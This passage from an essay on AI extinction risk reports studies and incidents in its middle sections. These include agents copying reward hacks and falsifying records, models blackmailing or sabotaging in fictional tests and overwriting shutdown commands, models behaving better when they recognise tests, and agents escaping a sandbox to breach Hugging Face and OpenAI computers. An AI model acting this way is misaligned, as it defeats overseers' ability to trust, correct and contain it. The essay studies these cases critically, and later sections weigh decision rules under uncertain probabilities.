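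Bamber and colleagues weighted specialists by how they did on test questions about ice and sea level, to which the researchers already knew the answers. Specialists got more weight if the true values fell inside their ranges about as often as they should and the ranges were narrow enough to be useful. Doing well on these questions does not prove that a specialist can foresee the collapse of an ice sheet, so glaciologists have a mild form of the AI forecasters' problem. It is milder because their test questions concerned the same ice and physics as the forecast, while the AI forecasters' test questions were mostly about exam scores and prices.

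Satellites measure the ice sheets' mass every month, so a glaciologist who predicts rapid loss will find out within a few decades whether it has begun. The next large batch of tournament questions, which will be resolved in 2030, covers global temperature, the cost of hydrogen and several AI milestones, but the answers will not show whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent was the better estimate of extinction by 2100.

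## Laboratory tests and incidents involving AI systems

Researchers can already test how today's AI systems behave. They can put a system in a situation where cheating or lying would help it succeed, count how often it does so, then change one detail and count again. The results are mainly relevant to the early premises of Carlsmith's argument, such as whether systems pick up aims their makers did not intend and act on them against instructions. They provide much less evidence about whether people could permanently lose control.

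### Cheating among AI agents

Agents are AI models that can use tools and work through long tasks without step-by-step direction. Developers grade much of agents' work automatically, and an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to do this from one another, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design, sample size and predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

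Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code for particular test inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task properly. An agent that followed these instructions could fail the test or report the fault, but it could not pass.

Most agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. These are the results for the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, in several of the experiments:

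| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

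The sentence about acceptance had a large effect by itself. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. Agents often cited a teammate's acceptance in their written reasoning, so they may have treated it as permission. But a teammate's cheat also shows how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which may be why many agents copied cheats the reviewer had rejected. Vaid thinks both explanations are possible.

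Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. When it came afterwards, 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

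In one experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. In the large networks, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. That is a good result, but 84 cases can't rule out rare failures. If the cases were independent, a model that cheated 3.5 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never cheating in 84 cases.

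About 80 per cent of the agents ran on a single model, every task was a programming problem, and AI models made the final decision about which code was a cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. A study of 100 Google DeepMind agents suggests that cheating can spread without a planted example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the automatic checker. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found and copied the fraudulent ones. Vaid adds that some agents in that study reported the cheating but had no way to stop it.

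### Training against misbehaviour

Developers can train against misbehaviour, so a high rate of it in one model may not appear in the next. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. They averaged results from three tests in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

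Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on these tests 22 per cent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user described an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked at least as well. The rate fell to about zero, even though the assistant in those conversations faced no temptation itself.

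This is evidence against treating misbehaviour as a fixed property of advanced AI. But training a model on near copies of a test can stop it misbehaving on that test without stopping it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way, and its blackmail rate came close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

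Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey cautions that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber attacks on real people and computer systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's view deserves more weight on the general question, because Kutasov and colleagues could measure their success only on a limited set of tests and audits.

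### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Other researchers soon reported similar successes, and many expected to be talking with apes soon. The psychologist Herb Terrace then videotaped all his team's sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and reviewed the tapes. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing, and that Nim's longest sequence of signs was a 16-sign plea for an orange.

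In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see the same mistakes in research on AI "scheming", the secret and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. They argue that studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, often lack proper control groups, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models in language suited to human minds.

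Summerfield and colleagues give convincing examples of overstated claims about AI systems. A researcher suggested that GPT-4 use the website TaskRabbit, and operated the site for it, in a test often described as GPT-4 hiring a worker to get past a check meant to block robots and pretending to be blind. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although bad players make such moves too.

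Summerfield and colleagues are also doubtful about tests of resistance to shutdown. In one test, models working through a series of mathematics problems received an instruction partway through to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Summerfield and colleagues think such results may show only that a model wavers between conflicting instructions. They imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, they argue, nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

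Researchers who build such scenarios usually make more modest claims than those in the headlines. In one team's scenario, a model traded illegally on inside information and then lied about it. The team called this single scenario an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how common such behaviour was. An Anthropic researcher, whom Willison (2026) quotes at second hand, said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". That is a legitimate aim, but the exercise closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put heavy pressure on the model, so the blackmail rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

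Vaid's experiments meet several of the objections. They have control groups and thousands of cases, and they define cheating by the code an agent submits, so identifying it doesn't require a theory of the agent's intentions. The agents also worked on plain programming problems with no threatening story. That makes the result harder to dismiss, though it is only evidence of cheating on a test, which is much less serious than scheming.

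Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model with an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us little about how he behaves at home. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree, since they think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. But an agent with access to a company's email could send a real threat, whether or not it was playing a part.

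### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. This became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the ability to check whether the model was well behaved "broke", and researchers restored it by suppressing the model's recognition of tests.

Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent, one fifth of the rate in situations the model takes to be real. To correct the figure, they need to know how often the model recognised a test, and that proportion will probably change with the next model.

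If a model treats an implausible scenario as fiction and plays the villain, testers will instead overestimate how often it would do the same in real use. Both very low and very high rates are therefore hard to interpret, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Climate scientists also have trouble with faulty instruments, but measuring the sea's temperature doesn't change it.

Summerfield and colleagues think some claims about test recognition go too far. In one study, researchers concluded that models often knew when they were being tested because the models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its own computer is. Their criticism of that study is fair, but the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence because it concerned the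 model's own behaviour during testing.

Testers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to find out why it acted as it did. This helps, but the written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hint, and the models often changed their answers to match it but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. The method may also be becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

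### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many of them found ways to contact one another and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

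OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that the company did not plan to release. About 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

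AI agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 19 July they had also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers, and no person had told them to do any of this.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

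METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. More than 90 per cent of those active on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in anyway, partly to help the others. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified their own records in small ways. In the cases METR saw, their written reasoning about this was concerned with fooling the automatic grader, not people.

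These findings challenge Thorstad's points about simple systems and about the bank he would not rob. The agents at OpenAI were advanced systems, and most of those on the board joined an attack that they had described as wrong in their reasoning. OpenAI also reports that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. But the agents were trying to pass a test, whereas Thorstad's main objection concerns systems that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and nothing comparable happened here.

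### Disputes about the incident

OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI names the search for answers online as a primary cause, whereas METR thinks the agents did it mainly to learn how the grader worked. The accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since OpenAI also describes how agents that already had the answers kept going because of the grader.

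It is harder to say how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If so, the board's users were mostly agents already inclined to misbehave, and the high rate of participation overstates how readily the behaviour spread. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

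Critics have also questioned the investigation. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators, and could remove anything not already public. The investigators could not experiment with the main model, study the later attack on OpenAI's own computers or examine how training had produced the behaviour. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued against calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could also decide whether to invite the investigators back.

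METR took no payment and says its report notes anything important to its conclusions that OpenAI removed. But METR also admits that, while drafting, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The basic facts are secure, since Hugging Face and OpenAI each disclosed the intrusion. The agents' motives are less certain, as are the causes in training, for which OpenAI is the only source.

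OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". Carlsmith had hoped that smaller accidents would make people careful, and Soares had doubted they would. Staff had seen agents using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. After the breach, OpenAI locked the model away, delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened its controls. The company responded to damage but missed the milder warnings before it, which offers little reassurance if a later failure could be permanent.

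### Short-lived results and rare disasters

Controlled tests of AI have one advantage over the attribution of global warming. Vaid could change a single sentence and run the experiment again, but nobody can rerun the past century without fossil fuels. However, climate scientists' findings from long records remain valid because carbon dioxide absorbs the same infrared radiation now as it did in 1850.

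AI test results apply to models that their developers will soon replace. Vaid mentions another team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Using newer models and a different set-up, Vaid found the reverse pattern. Publishing a test can also affect later models. Kutasov and colleagues used older models partly because developers had finished the models' basic training before the blackmail scenario appeared online, so the training data could not have included it. Outsiders cannot repeat the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

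One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that AI systems never break rules they have recognised, or never work together against instructions. It also gives a developer reason to act before anyone has measured the danger. To estimate how often such incidents happen, we would need to know how many similar runs ended without trouble. That would give us a rate for break-ins, but we would still need a way to estimate the risk of civilisation ending. Nobody can extrapolate from one to the other as astronomers do with asteroids, because nobody knows whether an AI disaster a million times worse is a larger version of the same event or a different kind of event. One difference is that Hugging Face was able to cut off the agents' access on 13 July, whereas an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible.

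How much the incident should change a person's estimate of the risk depends on how surprising it was. Suppose an incident of this kind had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who had put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent should raise their estimate to about 1.5 per cent, and someone who had put it at 20 per cent should raise theirs to about 27 per cent. Both should worry more, but they will disagree almost as much as before.

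## Weighing duties to future people when probability estimates conflict

Governments and AI companies must make decisions while people still disagree about the risk. Whether the disagreement affects a particular decision depends on how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a protective measure to be worth taking.

### The break-even probability

To find an option's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. By this standard a protective measure is worth its cost when

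p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, r the share of that probability the measure removes, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the measure. Rearranging gives the probability at which the measure just pays for itself:

break-even p = C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and cuts the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The measure breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The measure is worth its cost on the experts' estimate, which implies that it prevents an expected loss of 3 units, but not on the superforecasters' estimate, which implies only 0.38 units.

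The gap between the two medians affects the decision only when the measure costs between 0.38 and 3 units. If it costs 0.2 units, the break-even probability is 0.2 per cent and both groups should support it. If it costs 5 units, both should oppose it.

The loss can be as hard to estimate as the probability. The American judge Richard Posner tried this kind of calculation on a particle collider in New York that some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of disaster over ten years at one in a million, and the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss is therefore $500 million, which gives the collider a net loss of $100 million. But Posner had plucked the yearly benefits "out of the air", and he accounted for all future generations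 by doubling the value of the people now alive. Using a different value for a life, *The Black Hole Case* estimates the loss at about $180 trillion, which would give the collider a net benefit of $220 million.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI that could raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and moderate aversion to risk, a planner concerned with everyone's welfare should develop such AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. The planner would also give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even using the low estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for dismissing such fears. That calculation assumes the money removes the risk entirely. If it removed only a tenth, society should be willing to pay much less.

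### Combining the estimates into one

A government that can't choose between two estimates may want to combine them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics' final median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. The ordinary average of these is about 10 per cent, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5 per cent. If a measure has a break-even probability of 5 per cent, a government that uses the ordinary average should adopt it and one that uses the geometric mean should not, even though both have the same evidence.

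*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average with an example in which two experts give probabilities of 1 and 10 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2 per cent, and the ordinary average gives 5.5 per cent. The case for the ordinary average is strongest if one of the experts is right and we have no idea which. Each estimate then has an even chance of being correct, so by the laws of probability, our estimate should be their average.

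With an ordinary average, the result can depend on whether we combine the estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose both groups from 2023 see evidence that multiplies their odds of catastrophe by four. The sceptics move to about 0.5 per cent and the concerned group to 50 per cent, which average to 25 per cent. If we average the original estimates first and then apply the same evidence, we get 31 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 6.5 per cent in either order. *Support for geometric pooling* describes a related result for experts who start from shared assumptions. Except in trivial cases, no weighted average that gives every expert some weight can match what an observer would conclude by treating their opinions as evidence.

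But the geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme sceptics. If one person estimates 3 per cent and another one in a trillion, the ordinary average is 1.5 per cent and the geometric mean is about one in six million. Nobody could justify choosing one in a trillion over one in a billion, yet that choice would change the geometric mean about thirtyfold. The ordinary average seems better to methodical planners for deciding what to spend, because expected losses rise in proportion to probability. But it still requires a judgement about how likely each group is to be right, which is what the groups disagree about.

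### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Some philosophers think any single probability misrepresents evidence this poor, so they use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion that the evidence allows.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the idea with a die. If you know that one side has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind, because it comes from ignorance rather than randomness.

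People seem to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, discuss an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for guessing the colour of a drawn ball prefer the known urn, whether they must bet on red or black. No single probability can explain this, because it would have to make both red and black less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn.

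Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider every probability they think possible and judge each bet by the worst one:

value of an option = lowest expected value over all probabilities in the set

They prove that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions will choose as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, meaning that a mix of two equally attractive bets is never worse than either bet alone. For instance, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on guarantees an even chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contains.

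In the example with a break-even probability of 1 per cent, the expected losses, including the cost of the measure, are:

| Option | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.8 | 30 |
| Take the measure | 4.4 | 28 |

If we judge by the worst probability, we compare 30 with 28 and adopt the measure. In this case, that means using the experts' estimate. It therefore matters a great deal whose estimates we include, because adding one person who says 90 per cent would justify giving up as many as 90 units for the same measure. The rule is also less clear when protection has dangers of its own, such as delaying a medicine, because the worst case for acting may then differ from the worst case for doing nothing.

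A less pessimistic rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst and best cases:

value = α × worst expected value + (1 − α) × best expected value

The weight α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. Here we should take the measure if α is above about 0.24. Evidence about AI can't determine what α should be, so two governments with the same range of estimates could reasonably make different choices.

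Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that both rules ignore everything between the extremes, so a policy gets no credit for doing well under moderate assumptions. Rules that use every probability in the range are no better. Permitting any option that is best on at least one probability allows both acting and doing nothing, while requiring an option to be best on all of them rules out both.

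They examine robust satisficing, in which we look for an option that is good enough across as much of the range as possible:

value of an option = size of the part of the set where its expected value reaches a fixed threshold

Suppose we can accept an expected loss of up to 20 units, and we give equal weight to equal parts of the range from 0.38 to 3 per cent. Doing nothing is acceptable at any risk up to 2 per cent, which covers about 62 per cent of the range. The measure is acceptable up to 2.1 per cent, which covers about 66 per cent, so we should take it. If we can accept a loss of only 5 units, doing nothing is acceptable across about 5 per cent of the range and the measure across about 2 per cent, so we should do nothing. The measure is acceptable across more of the range for any threshold between 10 and 30 units, but someone has to choose the threshold.

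We could instead ask which option is best, not just acceptable, on the largest part of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote. If 60 per cent of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40 per cent want the tax alone, the combination wins. But if the ballot has two versions of the combination, each may get 30 per cent, so the tax alone wins. Letting voters approve of several options avoids the split. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue for a fixed threshold instead of a comparison with the best available option, because a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if we discovered that nobody could have prevented it.

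Climate analysts have used this approach. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for new technology and a combination of the two in 1,611 simulated futures. The combination did better when both severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were at least moderately likely. They could generate those futures because they had a model of how energy use, technology and the economy affect one another, and AI analysts lack such a model.

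Saying that an option is acceptable on "more" of the range also raises a philosophical difficulty, because it requires a way to measure parts of the range, which looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the measure needn't do this if the whole range is the right response to the evidence and no single member of it is the true probability. But many supporters of robust methods describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that they do believe in a true one.

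All these rules can go wrong if people apply them to one choice at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone who judges each bet separately by its worst case would reject both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 gain. A government that reviews safety measures separately could similarly reject two that work well together, if one helps only when AI progress is fast and the other only when it is slow.

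A range of estimates can also be so wide that ordinary evidence will not narrow it. This happens when it runs from 0 to 1, because someone who is certain that AI is safe will stay certain. A government that uses a range must therefore exclude some opinions from the start, so it needs a standard for deciding which estimates are credible.

### When the future is vast

Longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, argue that a catastrophe would be an enormous loss. If so, the break-even probability is tiny and the dispute over AI hardly matters. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a well-known version of this argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives.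 Cutting the chance of losing them by one-millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average.

Thorstad cites an estimate that about $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life from malaria, so $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. Suppose that a $1 billion AI safety programme cuts the risk of extinction by 10 per cent. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the programme is expected to save more lives than the bed nets if the risk is above one in five billion. Even Thorstad's 2021 estimate of the risk, 0.00002 per cent, is a thousand times higher than that.

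Many people find it absurd to base so much on such small probabilities. Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a large and certain good for a minute chance of something astronomically better. Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended ways of ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. But small risks add up. Someone who ignores every one-in-a-million risk will ignore 10,000 of them in a row, which together carry about a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The fanaticism objection has little force against a person who puts the risk from AI at 3 per cent, or even 0.38 per cent, and thinks a programme could remove a tenth of it. It has more force against a donor whose own contribution might lower the risk by one part in a billion.

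Thorstad objects mainly to the arithmetic. To get the full benefit in Bostrom's example, humanity must survive every other danger for ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, it must face an average extinction risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

If the risk in every century is q, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is (1 − q) ÷ q. At 20 per cent this is four centuries. In Bostrom's example each century contains a billion lives, so the expected future shrinks from 10¹⁶ lives to 4 billion. People who think humanity faces many grave dangers therefore have less reason to spend money on reducing any one of them, because another is likely to destroy us soon afterwards.

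Thorstad applies these corrections to a published proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. One of the proposal's models put the cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. The cost rises to about $35,000 to $100,000 if the background risk is 20 per cent a century and the programme helps only in the present century. He compares this with a benchmark of about $100 for good global health programmes. He adds that population may fall even without a catastrophe. Some demographers project only 20 to 30 billion more births if present trends continue.

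These corrections make the disagreement over probability matter again. With 4 billion future lives at stake, and at $5,000 per life saved, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would justify spending up to about $8 billion to cut the risk by a tenth. The experts' 3 per cent would justify up to $60 billion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, even the lower estimate would justify spending more than a century of the world's present output, so it would matter little which estimate was right.

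Longtermists can reply that risk may not stay high. If humanity becomes very safe after a dangerous period, most of the lost value returns. Thorstad doubts this will happen, partly because each generation would have to keep the risk low without being able to make later ones do the same. This is Gardiner's intergenerational storm over a much longer period. But longtermists need only some chance of lasting safety. If that chance is 1 per cent, Bostrom's future is still worth 10¹⁴ lives on average. In the discussion below *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reader complains that Thorstad neglects this uncertainty about which model is right, whereas the philosopher Christian Tarsney includes it. The complaint is fair, but the argument for spending now then depends on a small chance of an enormous future, which is again open to the objection of fanaticism.

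A different worry is cluelessness, our inability to know how our acts will affect the distant future. In Thorstad's example, a driver might accidentally run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. Longtermists hoped that preventing extinction would avoid the problem, because we can identify present dangers and have some idea how to reduce them. Thorstad answers that if longtermists overlooked three important factors in their calculations, they have probably overlooked others.

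One reply is to leave out the distant future and count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. A 10 per cent cut in the risk is then worth up to about $15 billion on the superforecasters' estimate and $120 billion on the experts'. This avoids most of the speculation, but it makes the protection of future generations a side effect of protecting ourselves.

### Justifying the risk to those exposed

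Calculations of expected value allow many small benefits to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists object to adding up people's interests in this way. On the version associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing individual complaints, so a million people's mild headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death.

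This is a problem for longtermists. Suppose a charity can either save five dying patients or pay for research that lowers each person's risk of death by one in a million in a country of 50 million. The research would save 50 lives on average, but if the charity chooses the patients, each citizen can complain only of missing a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* extends this reasoning to future people. Any particular future person has only a minute chance of ever existing, so their claim to our help is minute compared with that of the world's poorest people today.

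That argument takes the ex ante view, which discounts complaints by their probability before the outcome is known. On the ex post view, we consider what will actually happen to people and give their complaints full weight. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* that, on either view, efforts to prevent catastrophe conflict with plausible limits on adding up people's claims. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

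These arguments are mainly about whom to help. Unlike a charity choosing between good causes, a company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they would not otherwise face. Many rights-based theories treat imposing such a risk as a more serious wrong than failing to help. They can't forbid every risk, since that would rule out driving, so the test is usually whether the people exposed have consented, whether they share in the benefits and whether the risk is small enough.

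On the ex ante view, disputed evidence changes how strong a complaint is without removing it. Someone exposed to a 3 per cent chance (about one in 33) or a 0.38 per cent chance (about one in 260) of being killed by AI could reasonably demand a very good justification. If the true figure were one in five million, as Thorstad estimated, the complaint would be much closer to those we accept in daily life. Each developer also contributes only part of the total risk and can say that its rivals would build the system anyway. A country can make a similar argument about its emissions.

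The harder question is whose estimate a developer may use in its justification. People exposed to the risk could reasonably reject a principle that let the developer pick the lowest credible figure, since it profits from the choice and knows more about its systems than they do. But the developer could reasonably reject a principle that let the most pessimistic forecaster decide. Both sides might accept a principle that required the developer to disclose its evidence and let people without a stake in the outcome assess it. People could then complain about secrecy or carelessness before anyone had settled the probability.

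On the ex post view, probability matters less, because if a catastrophe happens, its victims will have the strongest possible complaint. Taken strictly, though, this view would also rule out ordinary activities that are almost certain to kill somebody eventually, so its defenders need some way to account for probability.

On both views, extinction is a strange case for a duty to future generations. People who must live in a world made hotter by our emissions can object to it, even if their existence depended on our energy policy, but the only people who could object to extinction are those it kills. A contractualist can therefore defend a strong duty to avoid extinction, owed mainly to people already alive and to children born before it happens, many of whom could still be living in 2100.

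## Precautionary duties that do not need an agreed probability

A precautionary principle allows or requires protection against serious harm before anyone has established the harm scientifically. Some versions need no numerical probability, so a government could use them to work out what it owes future people while forecasters still disagree about whether the risk of extinction from AI is 0.38 or 3 per cent. But applying these versions depends on how the harm would happen and what prevention would cost, which are also harder to determine for AI than for climate change.

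### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

Under the maximin rule, we choose the option with the best worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option is worth 7 or 6 units, depending on circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Under maximin we choose the first, because 6 is better than 5. If we knew that the circumstances yielding 7 and 15 were 99 per cent likely, we would be choosing an expected 6.99 units over an expected 14.9.

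The political philosopher John Rawls therefore thought maximin suitable only in special circumstances. Gardiner built his core precautionary principle of 2006 from Rawls's conditions and added a limit to realistic threats. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, we should follow maximin when:

- we cannot know the probabilities, or our knowledge of them is extremely insecure
- we care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
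- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes
- those outcomes are realistic.

AI meets the first condition more easily than climate change does. Gardiner (2004) points out in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* that the IPCC had already given probabilities of 90 to 99 per cent for some of its main predictions, so much of the climate problem was one of risk in the strict sense. The condition does fit climate extremes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Both AI and climate change could have unacceptable outcomes. Whether an AI catastrophe counts as realistic depends on how well we understand how it would happen.

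The second condition is harder to meet in the case of AI. People who give up fossil fuels can get energy from other sources, so they may lose little that matters as much as a stable climate, but people who give up advanced AI might lose cures for diseases that will otherwise kill them. They would also face the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so giving up AI does not guarantee a safe minimum.

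Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions cover only easy cases. Many rules recommend a precaution that costs almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, but their agreement doesn't help us decide what to do when the precaution is expensive or might fail.

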